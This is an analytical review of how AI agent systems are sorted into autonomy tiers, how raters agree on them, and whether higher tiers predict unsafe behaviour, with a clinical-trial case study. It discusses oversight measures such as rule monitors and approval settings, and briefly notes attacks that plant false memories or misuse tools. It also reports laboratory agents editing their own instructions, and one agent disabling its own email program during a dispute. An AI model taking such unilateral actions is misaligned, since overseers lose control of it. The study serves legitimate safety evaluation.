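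The table's entry for learning also fits ReAct poorly. It gives Agentic AI "continuous" learning, but Yao and colleagues mainly used a frozen model, whose internal settings do not change, and gave it one to six worked examples written by people. The model could use its notes within a task but carried nothing over to the next. Milosevic and Rabhi evidently know this, because their guide to choosing patterns recommends ReAct where "static behavior suffices". For lasting improvement, they recommend other patterns, such as Memory-Augmented, which stores experience, and Reflexion, in which an agent criticises its own work.

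The three-tier table uses a single tier to cover both an agent's reasoning and its self-improvement. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) avoids this difficulty by rating them separately, as two of eight dimensions. On its scales, a basic ReAct agent could rate as "reflective" in reasoning, because it can revise its strategy halfway through a task, but would rate no higher than "reactive" in self-improvement, because it adjusts to immediate feedback without acquiring lasting knowledge.

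The phrase "genuine agency" also calls for caution. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success at sequential tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to its alternation of thought and action.

Milosevic and Rabhi also introduce a second set of three tiers, for project complexity, which makes ReAct's position harder to follow. Simple Automation uses 3–5 patterns, Departmental Applications use 8–12, and Enterprise-Wide Systems in regulated industries use 15–20. ReAct appears under Simple Automation, which is for narrow tasks with "limited autonomy requirements", but their guide to choosing patterns lists it for tasks with high autonomy requirements.

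The two sets of tiers measure different things, and a small project can contain a sophisticated component, but neither fact explains how the same pattern can suit both a high and a limited need for autonomy. A risk officer who hears that a system is "tier 1" would also have to ask which set of tiers the speaker means.

### From a hospital's needs to 15 patterns

Milosevic and Rabhi demonstrate their method on a system that matches patients to clinical trials. They cite a figure that trials miss their enrolment targets 80% of the time. Many eligible patients never hear of a suitable study, and matching records to trials by hand is slow and error-prone. The proposed system would read patients' records, compare them with the entry criteria of many trials and recommend matches to a physician.

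The first step is to assess the job in four ways, each of which produces a list of patterns:

- **Autonomy.** Extracting, converting and validating data need LLM Agent patterns. Judging whether a patient meets complicated criteria needs Agentic AI patterns, including ReAct. Coordinating several agents, outside trial sites and physicians needs Agentic Community patterns.
- **Regulation.** American health-privacy law calls for access control, management of patients' consent and an audit trail. The risk to patients adds validation, explanations and a physician's final decision.
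- **Data.** Laboratory results arrive in a standard format, but clinical notes are free text. Hospitals and researchers also use different terms, so the system needs a Semantic Bridge, a pattern for translating terminology.
- **Learning.** The system has to keep relevant information from one evaluation to the next and explain its recommendations in terms that physicians can use.

The four lists contain 15 distinct patterns. Only the autonomy assessment uses the tier labels, and 12 of the patterns appear on at least one of the other three lists, so an architect would have found them without thinking about tiers. The remaining three are Hierarchical Planning, Orchestration and Negotiation. These also follow from ordinary needs, since the system has to break a large matching job into parts, coordinate its agents and deal with trial sites that have no standard interface.

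In the second step, the architects arrange the patterns in layers. The bottom layer obtains records and checks consent, the middle layer does the matching, and the top layer deals with outside organisations. The tiers are more helpful in this step because they provide a suggested order for building the system. The architects build reliable data components first, then add a reasoning agent that uses their output, and only then coordinate several agents with the staff. This order lets them test each part before making the system more complicated.

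The third step divides construction into stages:

| Stage | Patterns added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Automation | ReAct, Structured Extraction, Data Transformation, Validation, Memory-Augmented | 5 |
| Departmental Application | Access Control, Compliance/Governance, Audit Trail, Human-in-the-Loop, Explanation | 10 |
| Enterprise-Wide System | Orchestration, Inter-Agent Communication, Negotiation, Hierarchical Planning, Semantic Bridge | 15 |

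Milosevic and Rabhi say this division validates their guidance on project complexity. The totals fall within the recommended ranges, but the contents mostly don't match. The guidance adds coordination between agents at the departmental stage and the full set of governance patterns at the enterprise stage, whereas the hospital example adds governance first and coordination second. That order is probably right for a hospital, which needs privacy controls before it needs a team of agents.

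The stages also show that a component's tier reveals little about its safety. ReAct belongs to Agentic AI at every stage, but at the first stage the plan has no access control, audit trail or physician's approval, so a sensible hospital would try it only on test data. At the second stage it has all three. Anyone deciding whether the system may handle real patients' records would need to know the stage, which the label "Agentic AI" does not indicate.

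### What the third tier adds

An Agentic Community needs rules about who may do what. Milosevic and Rabhi write these rules in ODP-EL, the Enterprise Language of the international standard Open Distributed Processing. ODP-EL defines a community as a set of roles with a shared objective and a contract. A role such as "physician" or "criteria matcher" describes expected behaviour, and a person or a program may fill it, depending on the role's conditions.

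Participants hold tokens that represent the contract's rules. A burden is an obligation, a permit is a permission, and an embargo is a prohibition. In the matching system, all AI agents hold an embargo on making the final enrolment decision, and the physician holds the burden of making it. If staffing changes, that burden can pass to another physician, and the system records the transfer. A person or an organisation remains legally responsible even when a program carries out the task.

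Software can check rules in this form. One of them concerns consent:

permit(access data, *a*, *p*) → burden(consent, *p*) discharged.

It means that if participant *a* has a permit to read patient *p*'s data, someone must already have fulfilled the obligation to obtain *p*'s consent. Milosevic and Rabhi say that designers can prove such properties from the specification and that a monitor can check them while the system runs. The guarantee covers only whether an agent has the authority to act. An agent that misreads a kidney test and recommends a dangerous trial breaks none of these rules, provided that the patient consented and a physician makes the decision.

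The top tier also uses a different criterion. An LLM Agent differs from Agentic AI in how independently a single agent works, but a system becomes an Agentic Community when several participants work together under shared rules. The case study's data-access layer shows the problem. It has two roles explicitly assigned to AI, one that extracts records and one that manages consent. Both are LLM Agents, the lowest tier, but they belong to a community, which the scheme places in the highest tier.

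Adding supervision can even raise a system's tier. A single ReAct agent that enrols patients without asking anyone is Agentic AI. If the hospital makes a physician part of the system and requires their approval, the system becomes an Agentic Community, which Milosevic and Rabhi present as a further step up in autonomy. Replacing the physician with a second AI agent could leave the system in the same tier, because an Agentic Community need not involve people directly as long as someone is ultimately responsible. The tier therefore doesn't show whether a person approves the system's actions.

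The case study also lists Human-in-the-Loop, the pattern that gives a person authority over critical decisions, as an Agentic Community pattern, but it is not among the 13 in the catalogue. Access Control and Audit Trail are among the 13, although a single agent with access to a database would benefit from both. An architect who skips the community patterns because one agent seems enough could leave out the controls that the agent most needs.

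### The case for the scheme

Milosevic and Rabhi's best argument is for matching the verification method to the tier. They recommend ordinary software testing for LLM Agent patterns, behavioural tests and benchmarks for Agentic AI, and formal verification for the governance of communities. If no AI enrolled a patient in a thousand test runs, that would not prove that one never could. A rule enforced outside the model gives much stronger assurance, provided the agent cannot bypass it. They draw a comparison with software for aircraft and medical devices, where good architectural advice was not enough and regulators came to expect evidence that a system had the required properties. Formal verification is expensive, and reserving it for governance means a company need not write formal specifications for simple components such as format converters.

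This argument supports formal checks on authority whether or not the system is a community, since a lone agent that must never enrol a patient needs the same embargo as a team. The recommendation for the lowest tier is also somewhat optimistic. Milosevic and Rabhi acknowledge that a language model may produce different outputs from identical inputs, so a data extractor could pass a test one day and fail it the next. Testers would have to repeat each case many times, as they would for a more independent agent.

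They also designed the catalogue to apply to any model, reasoning that models change quickly while architectural patterns last. This helps architects, because a hospital could replace its model without redesigning the whole system. But it makes the tiers less useful for forecasting unsafe behaviour, since a safe model and an unsafe one receive the same tier when they run in the same pattern.

Another strength of the scheme is that it gives people roles and duties inside the system and requires the design to state which decisions belong to them. Many ladders treat people only as supervisors whose involvement shrinks at each level. The written rationales are also useful because someone who thinks that ReAct belongs in a lower tier can point to the sentence they reject, which most schemes don't allow.

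The clinical trial example shows that the scheme can organise a complicated design and record reasons for its parts. Milosevic and Rabhi also point to XMPRO, an industrial software company that uses ODP-EL tokens in its "Rules of Engagement", as early evidence that the approach is practical. They don't report failure rates for either case or compare either with a design made without tiers.

They also assigned the tiers themselves, with Anthropic's Claude helping to document and organise the catalogue. No independent raters tried to reproduce the assignments, and nobody measured whether systems built from higher-tier patterns break more rules. Researchers could test reproducibility with fairly little effort by removing the labels and rationales from the 46 entries and asking other architects to fill them in.

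### A similar division with a different top tier

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that reviews medical cases for safety. Its tiers are stages of review, not types of agent, and are inspired by the way a nurse refers a difficult case to a physician and then a specialist. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also divide systems into LLM workflows, agents and agentic AI.

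In Kim and colleagues' scheme, workflows have fixed steps, as Anthropic's do. An agent works towards a goal, chooses its tools and can recover from some failures. Agentic AI pursues several goals over a longer period, keeps a persistent memory and revises its plans as conditions change. Kim and colleagues give ReAct as one example of how an agent chooses tools, so it falls in their middle class. Sapkota and colleagues also use ReAct to illustrate an AI Agent, their lower class, but they mention it again among the planning loops of multi-agent systems.

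| Scheme | Usual class of a single ReAct agent | Main features of the highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Sapkota and colleagues | AI Agent, the lower of two | Several AI agents that work together |
| Milosevic and Rabhi | Agentic AI, the middle of three | Several participants, often including people, under shared rules |
| Kim and colleagues | Agent, the middle of three | Long-term planning and memory, with little supervision |

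Support for several agents is only one of nine characteristics of Kim and colleagues' top class. Most of the others concern independence, so their scheme is closer to a single scale. Like Comcast's levels, it combines properties that can vary separately, in this case memory and supervision.

The two three-tier schemes disagree most about human supervision. Kim and colleagues describe it as required for workflows, optional for agents and minimal for agentic AI. The clinical trial system is in Milosevic and Rabhi's highest tier, yet a physician makes every enrolment decision. A hospital that applied Kim and colleagues' description to that tier would expect the system to run with hardly any human involvement, which its rules forbid.

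The lowest tiers don't match either. Milosevic and Rabhi's catalogue includes a Workflow Agent pattern for structured processes, which they class as Agentic AI. Kim and colleagues treat a process with a fixed structure as the standard example of the bottom class.

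## Assigning a system to a tier and checking that raters agree

Two careful raters using clear definitions can still put a system in different tiers if they look at different versions of it, rely on different evidence or handle a borderline case differently. A good rating procedure sets rules for all three in advance.

### A rating procedure

1. Decide what to rate: a model, a product, a configuration or a single action.
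2. Gather evidence from documents, code, tests or logs.
3. Apply a written decision rule that covers mixed cases and missing evidence.
4. Record the tier, the evidence and the changes that would require a new rating.

Raters first have to decide whether to rate a model, a product, a configuration or single actions. A model alone has no tools or approval rules, so most autonomy scales don't apply to it. A product has both, but its users can often change them. A configuration fixes those settings, which makes it the best unit for decisions about supervision. Rating single actions is more precise, but it produces a list of ratings instead of one tier. Raters also have to decide whether to treat a group of agents as one system. Zheng and colleagues do, so they give their drilling-data system a higher capability level than any of its components.

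The decision rule matters most when an agent has mixed permissions, like the database agent that may read freely but needs approval for a reload. Suppose one night it makes 190 reads and 10 approved reloads. A rater who classifies it by its most common action will say it acts without approval, while a rater who uses its most consequential action will say it acts only with approval. Either rule is reasonable, but raters who use different ones will disagree about every agent like this.

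Published schemes also differ in which configuration of a platform they rate. Li and colleagues use the default or most typical one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rates platforms on which customers build their own agents by the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. A buyer may want to know what is typical, whereas a risk officer probably needs to know the most that the product can do. When there is no public information about a feature, Staufer and colleagues write "none found", and they write "none" only when they have confirmed that the feature is absent. Without that distinction, a rater might assume that an agent never asks for approval because its manual doesn't mention it.

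A rating can go out of date when a vendor changes a product's default settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions of the coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans began using auto mode from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier screens the agent's tool calls, so the user has fewer to approve. Auto mode remained optional on the Enterprise plan, and users who had pinned a different default kept it. Two people could therefore install the same product on the same day and start with different approval rules.

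Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or environment changed. For example, an agent given a tool that can edit a database might need approval in new situations. Requiring renewal after such changes is better than requiring it on a fixed date, but the rule is hard to apply to agents that can rewrite their own instructions, because their configuration may change without the developer noticing.

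### Evidence from documentation

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products that were publicly available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They opened accounts where they could to look at the interfaces, but did not test how the agents behaved. They rated autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five levels.

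Most agents operate across a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent received L2–L4, which runs from sharing the work with the user to contacting them only about obstacles and consequential actions. A range that wide gives little information about any particular session. The rating of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, is more informative because it is tied to identifiable stages. It is L1–L3 while a customer designs an agent and L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, received L4–L5 because users have little opportunity to intervene after submitting a request.

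Anyone can check ratings based on public documents, and researchers can produce them for products whose code is secret. But the ratings are only as complete as the documents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Staufer and colleagues asked all the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

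A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 fields, or 2.7%. Independent raters might disagree about autonomy levels more often than that. Reviewers who can see an existing answer may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. Many of the fields also record simple facts, such as a product's price or release date, which leave less room for disagreement than its level of autonomy.

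### Evidence from code

For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, and scored them on five attributes, each with three levels. The first two attributes in the table concern impact, meaning what the system could do, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
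|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up for specific actions | Runs arbitrary code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed interactions between agents | Flexible interactions with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
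| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters can find much of this in a few settings. In AutoGen, for example, a developer sets "human_input_mode" to "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications were rated at the highest level of autonomy for this attribute, and eight were for actions. Reading the code takes little work and can reveal a risky configuration before anyone runs it.

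A setting can still mislead, because it doesn't show by itself which decisions the user gets to make. An application may include one agent that talks to the user and several that work in the background without consulting anyone, so the user is technically in the loop but sees little of the work. Even an agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer supplied an automatic reply. The researchers also wondered how to compare an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools with one that asks after every mouse click.

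Outsiders usually can't use this method on commercial products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 23 of the 30 products were fully closed source.

### Evidence from assisted tests and logs

Feng and colleagues argue that code can't show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help while the agent attempts a set of tasks:

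1. The evaluators choose a pass mark, such as completing 80% of the tasks.
2. The agent works alone. If it passes, it is at L5.
3. If it fails, the helper may approve or reject its actions, which corresponds to L4.
4. If it fails again, the helper also offers advice and preferences (L3), and then becomes more involved in each further round.
5. The evaluators stop when the agent passes, and use a log of the help it received to assign a level.

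An agent at L1 would need all five rounds. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect and then add or remove help. Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure but don't report trying it.

An agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 72% of the tasks alone, 84% with approvals and 93% with advice. It would be at L5 with a pass mark of 70%, L4 with 80% and L3 with 90%. Harder tasks would also lower its level, even if its design stayed the same. This is a problem for Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design choice. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues want to replace that practice, and their test adds useful information about the help an agent needs, but it doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability.

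The test also handles incompetent agents badly. An agent that never consults anyone and fails most of its tasks can't receive L5, because it doesn't pass alone, even though nobody supervises it and its mistakes are a good reason to. Raters would do better to record the agent's success rate and its approval rules separately when deciding on oversight.

Raters can check logs of ordinary use to see what people actually allow an agent to do, though the best logs usually belong to the vendor. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own agents, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. A rater who knew only the product's default settings would therefore misjudge many of its experienced users' sessions.

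### Three placements of OpenClaw

The personal agent OpenClaw is difficult to rate as a single product because its capabilities depend on the access each user gives it. With access to one calendar, it is a very different system than it is with a work email account and a command line. According to Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), it has limited built-in security controls, can download and run outside code, and acts with whatever credentials it receives. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for communications and digital media, advises that safe use requires careful setup.

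Li and colleagues place OpenClaw at L2 by design and at L4 for people who choose "allow always". Zheng and colleagues say some people may think it approaches the top of their own capability scale, but they consider it debatable how many systems have got that far. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) judged that the OpenClaw agents in their laboratory appeared to be at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

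| Source | System | What the scale measures | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The platform, as designed and as many people use it | How much authority people delegate | 2 or 4, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | OpenClaw in general | Technical ability | Possibly near 5, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Shapira and colleagues | Six agents in a laboratory | Independence, including when to hand back control | 2, on a scale from 0 to 5 |

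Shapira and colleagues used Mirsky's scale, which has six levels:

- **L0, no autonomy.** A factory arm repeats fixed movements even if a part is missing.
- **L1, support.** A grammar checker suggests corrections.
- **L2, occasional autonomy.** A robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles.
- **L3, limited autonomy.** A surgical robot closes a wound and calls the surgeon if it detects unexpected bleeding.
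- **L4, full autonomy under constraints.** A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fenced site, where supervisors can override it.
- **L5, full autonomy.** A computerised agronomist runs a farm without human oversight.

An L3 agent must be able to decide when to hand control back to a person. Shapira and colleagues put the laboratory agents below L3 because the agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, even though they had unrestricted access to a command line and could edit their own operating instructions. One agent responded to a dispute over a secret by disabling its own email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues probably didn't misunderstand the scale, since Mirsky co-wrote the paper.

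"Level 2" means very different supervision in the two sources. On Li and colleagues' scale, a person approves every action. In the other, the laboratory agents were at level 2 with no restrictions on their use of tools. A risk officer who saw only the number might wrongly assume that someone was checking the agents' commands. On Mirsky's scale, an agent can also move up a level by getting better at recognising its limits, which could well make it safer.

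The configurations don't match either. Li and colleagues' L4 describes people who have switched off most approvals on their own installations. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated virtual machines, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but this feature often failed during the study, and an upgrade partway through fixed only some of the problems. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. Zheng and colleagues don't specify a configuration.

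To test whether raters disagree, someone would have to give them the same configuration, evidence and scale. They could, for example, rate the laboratory agents on Li and colleagues' scale. The agents didn't need approval for each action, so they would be above L2. One rater might choose L4, for agents that complete complicated goals from start to finish, because one agent set up an email service over several hours. Another might choose L3, for agents that work within a set scope, because the agents often got stuck and asked for help. The three published placements don't show this kind of difference in judgement, since no two of them apply the same scale to the same configuration.

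Raters may also disagree about how many agents a system contains. OpenClaw can start temporary sub-agents, but *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) classes it as a single-agent system because the sub-agents work under the main agent's authority. Google's ladder ranks a team of agents above a single agent, so a rater who counted the sub-agents separately could give OpenClaw a higher level.

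### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters independently place 100 systems in three tiers, with the same configurations and evidence in front of them. These results are invented:

| | Rater B: tier 1 | Rater B: tier 2 | Rater B: tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: tier 1** | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| **Rater A: tier 2** | 4 | 25 | 1 | 30 |
| **Rater A: tier 3** | 1 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

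The raters agree on 40 + 25 + 17 = 82 systems, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.82. They would agree on some systems by luck alone. If each rater kept the same totals but assigned the tiers at random, their expected agreement would be

*p*ₑ = (0.50 × 0.45) + (0.30 × 0.35) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.37.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

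κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.82 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.71.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Even with 100 systems, the estimate is fairly rough, and the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.59 to 0.83.

The correction for chance agreement makes a large difference when most systems belong in one tier. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two raters mark 100 items as pass or fail. Each passes 90 items, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is only 0.44. A company whose agents are nearly all simple assistants could get a similar result. If both raters put every system in the lowest tier, they would agree completely, but kappa would be undefined because the ratings would not vary.

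This also complicates the results of *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. Agreement among its three raters, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.64 overall. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The researchers suggest that actions were difficult to rate because developers can add custom tools or other frameworks, which the standard AutoGen settings don't reveal.

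The low kappa for actions may reflect the sample as much as the difficulty of rating actions. In the final scores, eight applications were at the highest level for actions and two were in the middle. Orchestration was more evenly spread, with two low, five in the middle and three high. If the raters' individual scores had the same spread, chance agreement would be 68% for actions and 38% for orchestration. The kappas would then imply nearly equal raw agreement, about 78% for actions and 80% for orchestration. A sample that included some agents with few powers would be a better test.

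### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between tiers 1 and 3 as no worse than one between tiers 1 and 2. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty according to its size. If *o* is the observed share of systems in each cell of the table, *e* is the share expected by chance and *w* is the penalty, then

κ_w = 1 − (Σ*w* × *o*) / (Σ*w* × *e*).

With linear weights and three tiers, a one-tier disagreement has a penalty of 0.5 and a two-tier disagreement has a penalty of 1. Quadratic weights square these numbers, so a one-tier disagreement costs only 0.25. In the invented example, the raters are one tier apart on 15 systems and two tiers apart on 3. By chance, they would be one tier apart on 44 and two apart on 19. The quadratic version is therefore

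κ_w = 1 − (0.25 × 0.15 + 0.03) / (0.25 × 0.44 + 0.19) ≈ 0.78,

compared with 0.74 for linear weights and 0.71 for none.

The choice of weights matters more in some real data. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They matched on five and were one point apart on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The researchers chose quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, so they could not have picked them because they gave the highest kappa. They also warn that one more match would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87, and they recommend the raw counts as a clearer summary for such a small sample.

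Quadratic weights suit scales on which a near miss does little harm. On an autonomy scale, a single step can separate an agent that needs approval from one that doesn't, so agreement is worth checking at each border separately. In the invented example, the raters disagree on whether a system belongs above tier 1 in 15 cases (kappa 0.70), but on whether it belongs in tier 3 in only 6 (kappa 0.81). A company that sends only tier 3 systems to its security team could reasonably care most about agreement on tier 3.

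### Why developers' answers were easy to classify

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, achieved much higher agreement, but they rated people's preferences and not agents. They asked software developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They then classified 1,535 written responses about particular tasks, from 448 developers, by the highest level of autonomy that each person would accept:

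| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L1 | AI has no role |
| L2 | AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work |
| L3 | AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves |
| L4 | AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto |
| L5 | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement |

The classification followed a fixed series of tests, from low to high autonomy, and stopped at the first match. One developer was happy for AI to "take over code review" but wanted mandatory human review afterwards, which made the answer L3. Answers that described AI taking action without mentioning approval or a veto received the boundary label L3–L4. About 8% of the responses received a boundary label of some kind, and the main statistical analysis preserved this uncertainty by treating each as lying somewhere between the two levels.

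Three language models from different companies applied the tests, and their majority vote decided each label. Two researchers then independently classified the responses of 67 participants. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each researcher and the models' majority. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 across all three sets of labels. One of the researchers had not helped develop the tests, so the agreement is less likely to come from the team's unwritten assumptions.

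These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.64 for AutoGen applications. Quadratic weights probably raised them, and everyone worked from the same short texts, whereas someone rating an agent has to find the relevant settings and decide which ones count. Still, Choudhuri and colleagues show that people can apply a five-level autonomy scale consistently when they have clear, ordered rules and identical evidence. Designers of agent tiers could copy the ordered tests and the boundary labels.

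### Agreement is not prediction

Kappa measures only how well raters agree with one another, so a high kappa doesn't show that the tiers predict safety. If raters sorted agents by the first letter of their names, kappa would be 1, but the tiers would almost certainly be unrelated to safety. In the invented example, kappa would still be 0.71 if exactly 10% of the systems in every tier took an unsafe action, even though a system's tier would then not help predict whether it took one.

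Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. Two people who read about OpenClaw's approval system might both give it L2, even though the installation they were rating had "allow always" switched on. Checking the live settings would correct the error, while adding raters who read the same documents would only make it look more certain.

When tiers predict risk, poor agreement between raters weakens the prediction. Suppose that rater A's tiers are correct and that 2%, 10% and 30% of the systems in tiers 1, 2 and 3 take an unsafe action. If rater B's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to risk, rater B's tiers would show rates of about 3%, 9% and 26%. Most of the difference between tiers would therefore remain at a kappa of 0.71. If rater B had assigned tiers at random, we would expect each tier to show the overall rate of 10%.

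## Testing tiers by putting the same model in different architectures

Even when raters agree on every tier, systems in the higher tiers may be no less safe than the rest. Several surveys nevertheless treat rising risk with autonomy as a general rule. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels and argues that each one brings new kinds of vulnerability. A question-answering bot at level 1 poses little risk because it follows a script. AutoGPT, at level 3, keeps a memory and chooses its own tools, so an attacker could plant false memories or trick it into misusing a tool. The survey's example for level 5 is Samantha, the fictional assistant in the film *Her*, so nobody can measure that level's risk.

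Su and colleagues also rated the risk of traditional AI, language models alone, and agents on eight attack surfaces, such as memory and tool use. They rated agents "high" on all eight and traditional AI no higher than "medium" on any. These ratings are judgements based on published research. The systems compared differ in model, task and access, so the ratings can't show how much of the risk comes from autonomy.

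*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) makes the more testable claim that merely wrapping a model in an agent framework "significantly increases its vulnerability", citing three studies from 2025. The survey also found that about half of the attacks in the literature exist only for agents, while about two in five carry over from the underlying model, unchanged or in a stronger form. A longer list of possible attacks is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how often the attacks succeed.

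In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) review agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They propose the rule that "autonomy raises failure severity", but state that it is qualitative and not an empirical measurement. For example, an assistant that only reads logs wastes time when it is wrong, while an agent that changes configurations can cause an outage. Of the 13 working systems they classified, one could only retrieve information, seven could diagnose problems, and five could propose or make limited changes. None demonstrated the top level of their scale, which is broad, independently assured control without a person.

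Their rule also concerns how bad failures are, not how often they happen. Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice in 5% of runs, at a cost of $100 each time, for an average loss of $5 per run. An agent that breaks something in only 1% of runs, at a cost of $10,000 each time, loses an average of $100 per run, so it is far more dangerous even though it fails less often. A list of permissions already shows most of what an agent could break, so a tier would be more useful if it predicted how often an agent fails.

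### What a fair test holds constant

Comparing products on the market can't isolate the effect of the tier, because vendors choose the model, tools and instructions together. In a fair test, researchers would run the same model on the same tasks in two architectures and score the results in the same way. For a model *m*, a task *t* and an unsafe action *U*, the effect of moving from architecture *a*₀ to architecture *a*₁ is

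*D*(*m*, *t*) = P(*U* | *m*, *t*, *a*₁) − P(*U* | *m*, *t*, *a*₀).

If risk rises with the tier, *D* should be above zero for most models and tasks whenever *a*₁ belongs to a higher tier. A positive average isn't enough, because the new architecture could make six models much worse and four somewhat better. The owners of those four would then be wrong to infer more risk from the higher tier.

Permissions have to stay the same too. Other experiments vary permissions and single components separately.

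### Six models in four architectures

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, came close to this design. The study, first released in March 2026 and revised in October, covers six models available in February of that year: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and two named after their developers, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

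- **Direct call.** The model answers once.
- **ReAct.** The model alternates between thoughts and actions for up to five rounds. It has a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the question.
- **Multi-agent.** The model answers, a copy with different instructions criticises the answer for safety and accuracy, and the original may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

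The questions came from four sets. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy set (500), users reveal their own opinions before asking for the model's, and the safe answer resists agreeing with them. XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. That makes 2,617 questions and

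6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808

answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because the wrong version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The registration also set a margin of 2 percentage points, within which two architectures would count as practically equal. The paper lists a few departures from the plan. For example, Gringras added Mistral Large 2, changed the statistical model, and replaced the original sycophancy questions after realising that they tested factual knowledge. The original questions became a control.

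| Architecture | Safe answers | Change from direct calls (95% interval) | One extra failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 answers |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 answers |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 answers |

The changes for ReAct and multi-agent are statistically detectable because the sample is very large, but they fall within the 2-point margin. Only map-reduce made a substantial difference. The last column is the "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine equal to 1 divided by the change in the failure rate. For map-reduce, it is 1/0.073 ≈ 14. That figure applies only to this mix of questions. On TruthfulQA alone, map-reduce caused one extra failure in every 5 answers, while on XSTest and OR-Bench it prevented some failures.

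Gringras also ranked the four architectures by complexity and tested whether safety fell as complexity rose. The trend was highly significant, but the whole drop came at map-reduce. The first three architectures scored nearly the same on safety, so the trend doesn't show that risk rises with each tier. Gringras concludes that complexity affects safety more like a threshold than a gradient.

The threshold doesn't match the usual border between tiers either. By Anthropic's definitions, ReAct is the only agent of the four, because the model decides whether to continue. Map-reduce is a workflow because it follows a fixed order of steps. Ranking agents as riskier than workflows would therefore have wrongly predicted that ReAct was riskier than map-reduce.

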